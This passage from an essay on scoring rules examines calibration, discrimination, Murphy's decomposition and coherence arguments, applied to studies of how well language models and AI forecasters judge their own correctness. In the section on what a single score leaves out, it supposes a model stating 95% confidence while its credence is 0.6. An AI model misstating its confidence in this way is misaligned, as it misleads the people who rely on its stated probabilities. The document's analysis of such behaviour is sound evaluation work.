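Selten also objected that log loss is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities, such as 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion, when people seldom have good grounds for choosing between them. McCutcheon replies that these differences rarely matter on average. Suppose a coin has a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing on its edge and a forecaster says 1 in 10 billion. This error raises the forecaster's expected log loss by only about 0.0001 per toss, because the large penalty applies only when the coin lands on its edge.

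These replies work better for a careful forecaster than for a language model that uses "100%" for "very sure". An evaluator could treat every 100% as 99.9%, which would give a false claim a loss of 6.9, or as 99.99%, which would give it a loss of 9.2. With a few such claims in a test, that arbitrary choice could decide which model came first. The rule would also no longer be strictly proper near the ends of the scale, where different reports would receive the same loss. Brier loss avoids these problems, but it treats 99% and 99.99% as nearly equal, with losses of 0.98 and 1.00 when the claims are false.

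One theoretical argument for Brier loss is that it is symmetric. Stating 90% with a credence of 0.7 adds 0.04 to the expected loss, compared with stating the credence itself, and so does stating 70% with a credence of 0.9. Under log loss, the two misstatements add 0.15 and 0.12. Brier loss and its multiples are the only strictly proper rules under which swapping the credence and the stated probability never changes the added loss. Selten thought that a fair rule should have this symmetry, since otherwise it would favour one of two rival theories before anyone knew which was right.

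The philosopher Richard Pettigrew also defends the symmetry, arguing that people have no intuition about whether accuracy is the distance from a belief to the truth or from the truth to the belief. Dunn replies that this gives us no reason to think the two distances are equal. His reply seems fair, and the symmetry looks more like a convenience than a requirement. Other arguments for Brier loss start from different assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of conditions that only Brier loss meets, and a third that allows every continuous, strictly proper rule that adds up the losses for separate claims.

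### Choosing a rule to fit the decisions

Levinstein suggests choosing a scoring rule by considering what people will use the probabilities for. In his example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet would be worse for her than carrying it for nothing, by enough that she should take it if the chance of rain is above 40%. Her decision therefore depends on whether the forecast is 35% or 45%, but not on whether it is 50% or 95%.

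Someone who doesn't know which decisions they will face can average the losses over all the thresholds that might apply, giving more weight to those that are more likely or have higher stakes. Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that this produces a proper rule, and a strictly proper one if every range of thresholds has some weight. Brier loss weights all thresholds equally. Log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. The spherical rule gives the most weight to thresholds near 50%.

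This also gives a reason to use strictly proper rules that doesn't depend on intuitions about accuracy. A person who wants to make good decisions and can't rule out any threshold will evaluate their own credences with such a rule.

On this approach, the best rule varies with the subject. Levinstein points out that a homeowner would pay much more for insurance if the chance of a fire were 1 in 100 than if it were 1 in 10,000, so a rule for scoring fire forecasts should be sensitive to differences between small probabilities, as log loss is. But log loss also distinguishes between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, a difference that would change hardly anyone's behavior. For rain, most decisions depend on whether the chance is above or below about a half.

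If people use a language model to ask whether two medicines are safe to take together, the difference between 95% and 99.9% matters a lot, so log loss (with a sensible cap) seems a better choice than Brier loss. For a general collection of factual questions, the evaluator usually doesn't know what readers will do with the answers. Brier loss is then a reasonable default, though it would be worth reporting log loss as well to see whether the ranking changes.

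### What a single score leaves out

The score for a single claim is not very informative under any scoring rule. A Brier loss of 0.25 is the lowest anyone can guarantee on a fair coin toss, but it would be poor for a question about the capital of Australia. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing forecasters who faced different situations, since some are much easier to predict than others.

Meteorologists try to correct for difficulty with a "skill score", 1 − L/L₀, where L is the forecaster's average loss and L₀ is the average loss of a simple reference forecast, such as the usual weather for the time of year. A perfect forecaster gets 1 and one who only matches the reference gets 0. Skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying rule is. For Brier loss, though, the advantage of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

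A good score also doesn't prove honesty. If a model states 95% for "Canberra", the correct answer, when its credence is 0.6, its Brier loss is 0.0025. An honest 60% would have given a loss of 0.16. Strict propriety guarantees only that exaggerating can't improve the expected score, as calculated from the model's own credence.

Finally, a single score can reward luck, as with the person who called heads at 90%. Suppose the evidence supports a claim to a degree of 0.7, and a careful model gives it a probability of 70% while a reckless one gives it 99%. If the evidence is a good guide, such claims will be true 70% of the time. When the claim is true, the careful model has a Brier loss of 0.09 and the reckless one has almost none. But the reckless model's expected loss is higher, at 0.29 against 0.21. Over a series of independent claims of this kind, the reckless model would have about a 15%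 chance of being ahead after ten and less than a 1% chance after fifty.

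## Calibration and discrimination over many claims

Averaging the loss over many claims reduces the effect of luck, but the average doesn't show what a forecaster gets wrong. Two models can have the same average Brier loss for different reasons. One may state probabilities that match how often its claims are true but differ little between true claims and false ones. The other may almost always give true claims higher probabilities than false ones, but the probabilities don't match how often the claims are true.

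The first model is well calibrated. The second has good discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones.

### Splitting the average Brier loss

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate the two. Sort the claims into groups that share a stated probability p, and let o be the share of a group that turned out true. The group's average loss has the same form as the expected loss in the proof that Brier loss is strictly proper, with o in place of the speaker's credence:

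(p − o)² + o(1 − o)

The term (p − o)² is zero if the stated probability p matches o, the frequency of true claims in the group. Even then, the term o(1 − o) is positive unless the group's claims are all true or all false.

Now let b be the base rate, meaning the share of all the claims that are true, and average over every claim. The average of o is b, so the average of o(1 − o) is b minus the average of o². The average of (o − b)² is the average of o² minus b². Adding these two results gives b − b², so the average of o(1 − o) must be b(1 − b) minus the average of (o − b)². Murphy's split follows:

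Average Brier loss = average of (p − o)² − average of (o − b)² + b(1 − b)

The average of (p − o)² is the miscalibration. Meteorologists call it "reliability", which is confusing because zero is the best value. The average of (o − b)² is the resolution, which measures how far the forecaster has sorted the claims into groups that differ from the base rate. Resolution is subtracted because good sorting lowers the loss.

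The last term, b(1 − b), is the base-rate uncertainty. It depends only on the claims and equals the average loss from giving every claim the base rate as its probability. It is 0.25 if half the claims are true and 0.09 if nine in ten are. An average loss of 0.10 would therefore be very good on the first set of claims but worse than always giving the base rate on the second.

### Three forecasters

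Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo give probabilities for the same ten claims, five of which are true. Ana says 50% every time. Ben says 80% for five claims, four of which are true, and 20% for the other five, one of which is true. Cleo says 60% for every true claim and 40% for every false one.

Ana is off by 0.5 on every claim, so her loss is 0.25. Ben has a loss of 0.04 on eight claims and 0.64 on two, which averages to 0.16. Cleo is off by 0.4 every time, so her loss is also 0.16.

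| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Cleo | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Ben and Cleo tie for opposite reasons. Ben's probabilities are exactly right for what he knows. If he can't tell which of his five likely claims is false, 80% is the best probability he can give each one, so all his loss comes from not knowing more. Cleo can tell every true claim from every false one, and she loses only because she states less confidence than that ability justifies.

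Someone who had seen enough of Cleo's forecasts could replace each 60% with 100% and each 40% with 0%, which would reduce her loss to zero, but no such relabelling would help Ben. However, a person who sees a single forecast and takes it literally is better off with Ben's. If they act only on claims with at least a 70% chance of being true, they would act on five claims using Ben's forecasts, four of them true, and on none using Cleo's. Most chatbot users are in this position because they don't keep records of how often the chatbot's "60%" comes true.

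The tie is also peculiar to Brier loss. The average log loss is 0.500 for Ben and 0.511 for Cleo.

### Calibration error and its faults

Models rarely state the same probability often enough to form large groups, so researchers usually sort claims into bins such as 60–70% and 70–80%. For each bin, they calculate the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the share of claims that are true. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of claims in each bin. It is 0 for Ana and Ben and 0.4 for Cleo.

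Ana's perfect score shows the most serious problem with this measure. Anyone who states the base rate for every claim has no calibration error, however little they know about the individual claims. A model that usually gets 60% on an exam could write "60%" after each answer and be perfectly calibrated.

Calibration error also depends on the questions. A model that gives every answer a probability of 80% has a calibration error of zero on questions it gets right 80% of the time, and of 0.4 on questions it gets right 40% of the time.

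Calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. If we put all of Cleo's claims into one bin, her average stated probability is 50% and half the claims are true, so her calibration error falls from 0.4 to zero. Very narrow bins contain too few claims, so a small test with many bins can make a well-calibrated forecaster look poorly calibrated. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 70% about ten claims, the share that are true will differ from 70% by 11 percentage points on average. With 100 claims, the average difference is about 4 points.

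Murphy's split has the same weakness. If a forecaster never repeats a number and each claim forms its own group, every o is 0 or 1, and the miscalibration term equals the entire Brier loss.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use ten bins of equal width but acknowledge that the results are sensitive to this choice. They rely mainly on the Brier loss, which needs no bins. They also report the average of p − v without squaring it, which is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. That is a useful addition, because ECE hides the direction of the error.

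### Measuring discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true claims with a stated probability above each possible cut-off against the share of false claims above it. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its definition of AUROC.

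Five true claims and five false ones make 25 pairs of one true and one false claim. In Ben's forecasts, the true claim has the higher number in 16 pairs, the two tie in eight, and the false claim has the higher number in one. Ties count as half, so his AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. Cleo's is 1, and Ana's is 0.5, the same as for random numbers.

AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. Cleo would still have a perfect score if she gave true claims 99% and false ones 98%, so the measure can't detect overconfidence. It also depends on the mix of questions. If half of a test is easy arithmetic and half concerns events that nobody recorded, a model can get a high AUROC by giving higher probabilities to its arithmetic answers, even if those probabilities don't distinguish its correct sums from its wrong ones.

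### How well models know when they are right

Early findings were fairly encouraging. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, two 2022 studies, one by Kadavath and colleagues and one by Lin and colleagues, showed that models could express calibrated confidence when asked in the right way. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that asking a model for a probability could give useful estimates, though Khaitan and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that models' stated confidence tends to exceed their accuracy. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in those studies.

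ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they have kept private. The questions include spatial puzzles, exact calculations and requests for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest are about things that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier losses, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a loss of 0.105. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the expected loss of someone who guesses at random among four options and says 25% each time.

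The near-tie with the volunteer looks worse for the models once we allow for base rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. Stating 82.7% for every answer would have given it a loss of 0.143, and the probabilities it actually stated improved on that by 0.040. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly, so a constant guess would have given a loss of 0.208, and the volunteer improved on that by 0.103. (The volunteer's accuracies on the four types of question average only 66%, and using that figure would make the improvement slightly larger.) This volunteer's confidence was much more informative than Gemini's, though one person is a tiny sample.

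The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a loss of 0.367. Nearly all its stated probabilities were close to 25% or above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale and was underconfident on all four types of question. More reasoning seemed to help up to a point. GPT-5 had a loss of 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions by working through evidence. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-sol, was clearly overconfident. In the easier "clean" condition, it gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of them were right. The figures were almost the same when the evidence was buried. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its stated probabilities over more of the scale, and was close to calibrated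 with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

GPT-5.6-sol's overconfidence adds only (0.985 − 0.829)² ≈ 0.024 to its Brier loss. Its lack of discrimination matters more to a reader. About one in six of those 123 answers was wrong, but nearly all of them had roughly the same stated probability, so a reader couldn't use the probabilities to tell which answers to check.

Khaitan and colleagues gave a closely related model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a much harder task. They asked it to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis (the study of shapes using calculus) that it believed it had at least a 50% chance of solving. It gave a probability for each problem before trying to solve it. Thirteen problems were excluded because they were already solved or faulty. For the other 87, the model's average probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or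 10.3%.

The Brier loss was 0.351. Using the five bands of probability that Khaitan and colleagues report, Murphy's split comes to

0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350

with the small difference due to rounding and to variation within the bands. Most of the loss is miscalibration. A forecaster who had somehow known the overall success rate and stated 10.3% for every problem would have had a loss of only 0.093, about a quarter of the model's.

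The model ranked the problems better than it estimated its chances of solving them. Its ranking had an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it had given at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the problems it rated highest but ignore the probabilities themselves. The AUROC is based on only nine solutions, some of which depended on the same argument, so it could easily be quite different on another list of problems.

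*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 each had a calibration error of 0.12 and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 0.13, while the other models did worse. These three differed more at the highest confidence level, where GPT-5.2's confidence was within one percentage point of its accuracy, compared with a gap of 5 points for Claude and 12 for Gemini. That difference matters to anyone who plans to check only the answers a model is unsure about.

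### The hardest exam

The most widely quoted calibration figures come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 experts. When the test first appeared, the models tested answered fewer than 10% correctly and had calibration errors above 80%. By late 2026, the top leaderboard entry answered 54.8% correctly, with a calibration error of 39%.

Higher accuracy would have produced some of this improvement even if models had learned nothing about their own limits. A model that always gives 95% confidence has a calibration error of 90% if it gets 5% of the questions right, and 40% if it gets 55% right. But accuracy doesn't explain everything, since the next two entries on the leaderboard had nearly equal accuracies, 46.5% and 46.4%, and calibration errors of 20% and 51%. A model with the second entry's accuracy could get an error of 51% by giving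 97% confidence for every answer.

The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists calibration errors from February 2026 of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6. So Claude Opus 4.6 was overconfident on this exam but underconfident on all four types of question in *ConfidenceBench*.

The way the organisers chose the questions probably explains part of the difference. They sent a question to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it, or had done no better than chance if it was multiple choice. This kind of selection can make even a well-calibrated model look badly overconfident. Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, and 900 of them are right. If a test keeps only the 100 questions it got wrong, the model's confidence on that test will be 90% and its accuracy will be zero. Newer models were not used to select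 the questions, but they are likely to make some of the same mistakes as the older ones.

This criticism doesn't apply to the mathematics problems, which the model selected by its own stated probability. A calibrated forecaster is also calibrated on the subset of claims to which it gives at least 50%. The model's poor results on these problems are therefore better evidence of overconfidence than the exam results are.

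Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because they make a model that is confident and right look overconfident. A 2025 FutureHouse investigation, reported in *Humanity's Last Exam*, suggested that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's team partly replicated this finding, and the organisers have since released a version that they keep updating.

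Scale Labs also calculates the exam's calibration error differently from most studies. It squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. If two equally full bins have gaps of 0 and 40 points, the ordinary calibration error is 20 points and this version is about 28. The exam's figure of 39% is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.12 for filling gaps in proofs.

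### When confidence runs backwards

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked four small open models, from the OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families, to state their confidence in their answers. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, so a wrong answer usually had a higher stated confidence than a right one.

If Ben mixed up his labels and said 20% wherever he meant 80%, and vice versa, his resolution would still be 0.09, because his groups would differ just as much. But his AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0.20, his miscalibration would rise to 0.36, and his average Brier loss would be 0.52. Anyone who knew about the mix-up could reverse his numbers. Similarly, reversing the ranking of claims by a model with an AUROC of 0.28 would give an AUROC of 0.72.

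These results are not a good reason to trust the claims a small model is least sure of, because Mason and Anand chose many of their questions to provoke fabrication. Some were about invented syndromes or conference talks that never happened, and others were about facts that are true but sound unlikely, such as the cube-shaped droppings of wombats. The models were most confident about the plausible inventions. Mason and Anand suggest this is because a model trained to write fluently can invent something more smoothly than it can recall an obscure fact. The pattern may well be different for ordinary questions, and the models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters.

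Mason and Anand also tried to detect fabrication from the models' token probabilities. In a test with 100 answerable questions and 100 designed to provoke fabrication, they measured how widely a model spread its probability over possible next tokens. This measure had an AUROC of 0.757. It failed for citations because the probabilities were less spread out when the models wrote fake references than when they wrote real ones.

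They argue that the underlying problem doesn't depend on a model's size. Suppose a user asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. A model that sees only the question can't reliably do the right thing in both cases. The proof is correct, but it leaves out the option of stating a probability. The model could give its best guess and say there is a 50% chance that the study exists. So the proof doesn't show that stated confidence has to be uninformative, and Claude Opus 4.6's results in *ConfidenceBench* suggest that it need not be.

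### Why the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement about calibration comes from differences between the tests. A model can seem underconfident on easy questions and very overconfident on questions chosen because models fail them. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) argues that comparisons between models should control for accuracy, because doing so can reverse their ranking. The paper also cites earlier work in which reasoning improved calibration on reasoning problems but had mixed effects on factual questions. Larger models were often better calibrated, though this also depended on the task.

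Studies also differ in what they require the model to judge. In the mathematics study, a model had to predict whether it would succeed at something it hadn't tried. In most of the others, it estimated how likely an existing answer was to be right, which is easier because the model can look for mistakes in the answer. Different ways of extracting a confidence from the same model can also disagree, so a finding about stated numbers may not hold for token probabilities. Developers can also train models to be better calibrated, so two models of similar ability may differ in calibration.

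The best models' stated probabilities seem to be usually informative about which answers are right, but often too high on difficult material. A model that is well calibrated on one kind of question may not be well calibrated on another.

### Forecasting events that have not happened yet

Questions about future events avoid several of these problems. The answers can't be in the model's training data, because the events haven't happened yet, and nobody can choose the questions based on which ones models got wrong. People can also forecast the same events with the same public information. Evaluators may have to wait months for the outcomes, and they still have to decide what happened.

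ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark continually adds new questions. Some, such as whether a particular political event will occur, come from prediction markets. A program generates others from databases of, for example, share prices or armed conflicts.

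Superforecasters were more accurate than language models at first. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier loss of 0.101, against the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports a loss of 0.102 for xAI's Grok 4.20, tested in October 2025, and about 0.085 for the superforecasters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a year earlier, had 0.117. These losses are adjusted for the difficulty of the questions each forecaster faced, so comparing GPT-4.5's loss in one report with Grok 4.20's in the other could be misleading.

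By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. Overall it trailed the superforecasters, but a system exactly as accurate as they are would trail by at least that much about 41% of the time. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it, particularly for xAI and Google DeepMind.

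ForecastBench now converts Brier loss to a scale from 0% to 100%, where higher is better, without changing the rankings. The score is 1 minus the square root of the loss, so a loss of 0.25 becomes 50% and a loss of 0.09 becomes 70%.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and answered none of the same questions as the newest models. The result therefore depends on the adjustment for difficulty, which the Forecasting Research Institute says becomes less reliable over time. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also points out that most of the questions with known outcomes so far are short-term or come from databases, where AI has built-in advantages. It comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result.

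Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that an AI system that relies on market prices will repeat the markets' mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders concluded that the US central bank would stop tightening monetary policy, while the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. One episode doesn't show that AI systems would have got it wrong, but the general point seems reasonable. A system that mostly repeats the market price can be accurate without adding any information to it.

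The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by having professional forecasters and AI bots predict the same events at the same time, with the professionals' answers hidden from the bots. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into a team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots, which it picks using other questions. The scores come from a logarithmic rule, so they are not Brier losses. A negative score means the bots did worse than the professionals.

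| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest difference between the bots and the professionals is far too small to distinguish from chance. The spring result was also inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

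In the summer, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't improve its score. With all 274, it scored −12.08, presumably because the weaker bots outnumbered the good ones.

AI systems have also done well in other tournaments. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, noted in August that they held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with one of the companies that make such systems and compares these results to exhibition matches. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The Metaculus evidence supports "equal" better than "beat". Alexander thinks the next task is to test these systems on less traditional questions, such as how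 one event would change the probability of another.

These results don't show that a chatbot's "80%" is as good as a superforecaster's. The leading systems search for news, break a question into smaller ones and combine the forecasts of several models. Alexander estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind these systems. Metaculus also entered 65 bots in the spring tournament, each running a single model with the same simple prompt, and only one finished in the top 20.

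AI systems can match expert forecasters, yet one of the strongest models expected to solve 54 of 87 problems and solved nine. One likely reason for the difference is that tournament questions often have a useful base rate. A system can look up how often incumbents win or how much a share price usually moves in a month, and Metaculus tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo. The model had no such record of how often it solved open problems in geometric analysis. Khaitan and colleagues have now supplied one, so a simple test would be to show the model its result and ask it to forecast its success on a new list.

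## Probabilities that contradict one another

Calibration and discrimination compare a model's probabilities with what turned out to be true, but some faults can be found in the probabilities alone. Suppose a model gives "It will rain tomorrow" a probability of 60% and "It will not rain tomorrow" a probability of 60% too. Exactly one of these claims will be true, so their probabilities should sum to 100%, but they sum to 120%. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability, so this pair is incoherent.

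A model that gives a 60% probability to rain and 60% to no rain is less accurate than it could be, whether or not it rains. If it rains, the Brier loss is 0.4² = 0.16 on the first claim and 0.6² = 0.36 on the second, for a total of 0.52. If it stays dry, the two losses swap and the total is the same. A model that said 50% for both claims would have a total loss of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. Its total log loss would also be lower, at 1.39 instead of 1.43. The improvement is small, but it doesn't require knowing anything about the weather.

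Incoherence isn't always so easy to spot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of someone who is more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. The first claim entails the second, so it can't be more probable. If this person gives "more than five" 50% and "more than six" 70%, they would do better to give both claims 60%, however many novels she wrote:

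| Number of novels | Brier loss with 50% and 70% | Brier loss with 60% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| More than six | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Exactly six | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Five or fewer | 0.74 | 0.72 |

### Why a better set always exists

We can see why this works for Brier loss by drawing each pair of probabilities as a point in a square, with the probability of rain along the bottom and the probability of no rain up the side. Only two corners represent possible weather, (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't. The total Brier loss is the squared distance from the point to the corner for the actual weather.

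Coherent pairs lie on the diagonal between those two corners. The pair (0.6, 0.6) lies off it, and the nearest point on the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5). The line between these two points meets the diagonal at a right angle, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either corner:

0.52 = 0.02 + 0.50

The 0.02 is the squared distance to the nearest point on the diagonal, and the 0.50 is the squared distance from that point to the corner. Moving to that point reduces the loss by 0.02 whatever the outcome. In general, if the two probabilities sum to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each reduces the total loss by e²/2.

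The proof for larger sets of claims is similar. Each logically possible combination of truths and falsehoods is a point. The coherent sets of probabilities are the weighted averages of these points, and together they form a solid with flat sides and no dents. An incoherent set lies outside the solid. The line from the incoherent set to the nearest point of the solid makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from that nearest point to any possible combination. The nearest point is therefore closer to every possible combination than the incoherent set is.

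Coherent probabilities can't be improved in this way. Because Brier loss is strictly proper, someone who holds them expects any other set to have a higher loss. Expected loss is a weighted average of the losses in the possible cases, so any other set must have a higher loss in at least one case.

### From the theorem to an argument about belief

Bruno de Finetti published a version of this theorem in 1974. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used a similar result to argue that people ought to have coherent credences. In its current form, the argument runs roughly as follows:

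1. What makes one set of credences better than another, apart from its practical uses, is accuracy.
2. A legitimate measure of accuracy is strictly proper and continuous, meaning that a small change in a credence never makes the loss jump.
3. Under any such measure, every incoherent set has a coherent rival that is more accurate in every possible case.
4. Under any such measure, no coherent set has a rival that does at least as well in every case and better in some.
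5. It is irrational to hold a set of credences if a rival is certain to be more accurate and nothing improves on that rival in the same way.
6. So it is irrational to have incoherent credences.

An older argument about betting goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. Someone with a credence of 60% in rain and 60% in no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and always get back $1. Joyce's argument reaches the same conclusion without assuming that the believer bets or cares about money.

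Step 4 answers Alan Hájek's demand that anyone who shows that something bad happens to people with incoherent credences must also show that it doesn't happen to people with coherent ones. Pettigrew (2018), in *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, illustrates the point with a game in which players receive whatever sum they name. They could always have named a larger sum, so for every choice there is a better one. Joyce accepts that every choice in this game is irrational. Pettigrew thinks that being rational means doing as well as the situation allows, so no choice is irrational merely because a better one exists. Step 4 shows that choosing credences is not like playing this game.

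### Whether the measure assumes the conclusion

The argument fails if we measure inaccuracy by the absolute gap between a probability and the truth. The pair 60% and 60% has a loss of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and so does the pair 50% and 50%. For any pair, the loss with rain and the loss without rain add up to 2, so no pair can beat another in both cases. With three possible answers, an incoherent set can even beat a coherent one in every case, as in Levinstein's urn example. Defenders of the argument need to reject the absolute gap for a reason that doesn't assume coherence.

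The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes several attempts. Joyce's 1998 version required that when two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, a set halfway between them be less inaccurate than either. His reason was that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue". Patrick Maher pointed out that this reason supports only a weaker rule, that the halfway set is no more inaccurate than either. The absolute gap satisfies the weaker rule.

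Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew later derived Brier loss by assuming that inaccuracy depends on straight-line distance from the truth. They gave no reason to prefer this to distance measured along a grid of streets, which leads to the absolute gap.

In 2009 Joyce argued that a legitimate measure of accuracy must never rank a rival at least as high as a coherent set of credences in every case and higher in some. He reasoned that any coherent set could match the known chances and would then be the only rational set to have. But suppose a god tells someone that a certain incoherent set is the only rational response to their evidence. By parallel reasoning, no legitimate measure could rank a rival above that set in every case either. Replying that the god must be lying because incoherent credences are never rational would assume what Joyce's argument was supposed to prove.

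Strict propriety may also seem to assume coherence. An expected loss weights the two possible outcomes by c and 1 − c, but someone who gives both a claim and its negation 60% has no single pair of such weights. Pettigrew describes a person deciding whether to take an umbrella who gives rain 90%, but gives "rain, and Theresa May is Prime Minister" 10% and "rain, and she is not" 10%, which add up to only 20% for rain. Whether the umbrella seems worth taking may depend on which probability of rain the person uses.

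A more recent proposal by Williams and Pettigrew avoids this problem by counting true claims instead of calculating expectations. If someone must give the same probability to three claims, and two of them are true, a legitimate measure should rank two thirds as the most accurate choice. Brier loss does, but the absolute gap ranks 100% as the most accurate, even though one claim is false. Williams and Pettigrew prove that if a measure is continuous and adds up the losses for separate claims, passing the general version of this test makes it strictly proper.

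I find this the most convincing of the attempts, because the test doesn't refer to anyone's beliefs or whether they are coherent. A defender of the absolute gap could still reject it, but they would have to say that 100% is the most accurate probability for a group of claims of which a third are false.

### If nobody can say which set is better

Aaron Bronfman raised a different objection, that a better set of probabilities exists under each strictly proper measure but may not be the same set under all of them. In Pettigrew's example, Phil gives a claim 90% and its denial 20%. Under log loss, the coherent sets that beat Phil's whether the claim is true or false give the claim between about 84.9% and 85.9%. Under the spherical rule, the range is about 83.9% to 84.8%. The ranges don't overlap, so no coherent set beats Phil's under both rules.

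Joyce replies that an argument can show someone is irrational without telling them how to improve. Pettigrew agrees but thinks the objection still holds. If there is one true measure and Phil doesn't know which it is, he must consider four possibilities, because the claim may be true or false and the true measure may be log loss or the spherical rule. No other set of probabilities is more accurate than his in all four. If instead one set counts as more accurate than another only when all the legitimate measures agree, then again no set is more accurate than Phil's in every case. The argument would work if Phil had to choose a measure of his own, but Pettigrew sees no reason why he must.

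Pettigrew responds by arguing that Brier loss is the only legitimate measure. His argument relies on the disputed symmetry of Brier loss, and it implies that ruling out an innocent suspect can make a detective less accurate.

Bronfman's objection seems less serious in practice. Phil's probabilities are ten percentage points too high in total, while the corrections under the two rules differ by about one point. It would be odd if that difference justified leaving the whole excess uncorrected. And an evaluator who has announced a scoring rule has already chosen which measure to use.

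A greater practical difficulty is that a speaker may not know which claims contradict each other. Full coherence requires complete confidence in every logical truth, however long its proof. A model that gives a difficult theorem a probability of 60% because it hasn't found a proof is therefore incoherent, even though 60% may be reasonable. The argument is most useful when the logical connection between claims is easy to see, as with a claim and its denial.

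### When the evidence seems to favour an incoherent set

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson argue that an accurate set of credences might conflict with the evidence. In *Round Table on Coherence (Part II)*, Fitelson calls this an "evidential gap" in arguments like Joyce's. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, and gives heads 70%, as the evidence suggests, but gives tails 60%.

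| Credences | Brier loss if heads | Brier loss if tails |
|---|---|---|
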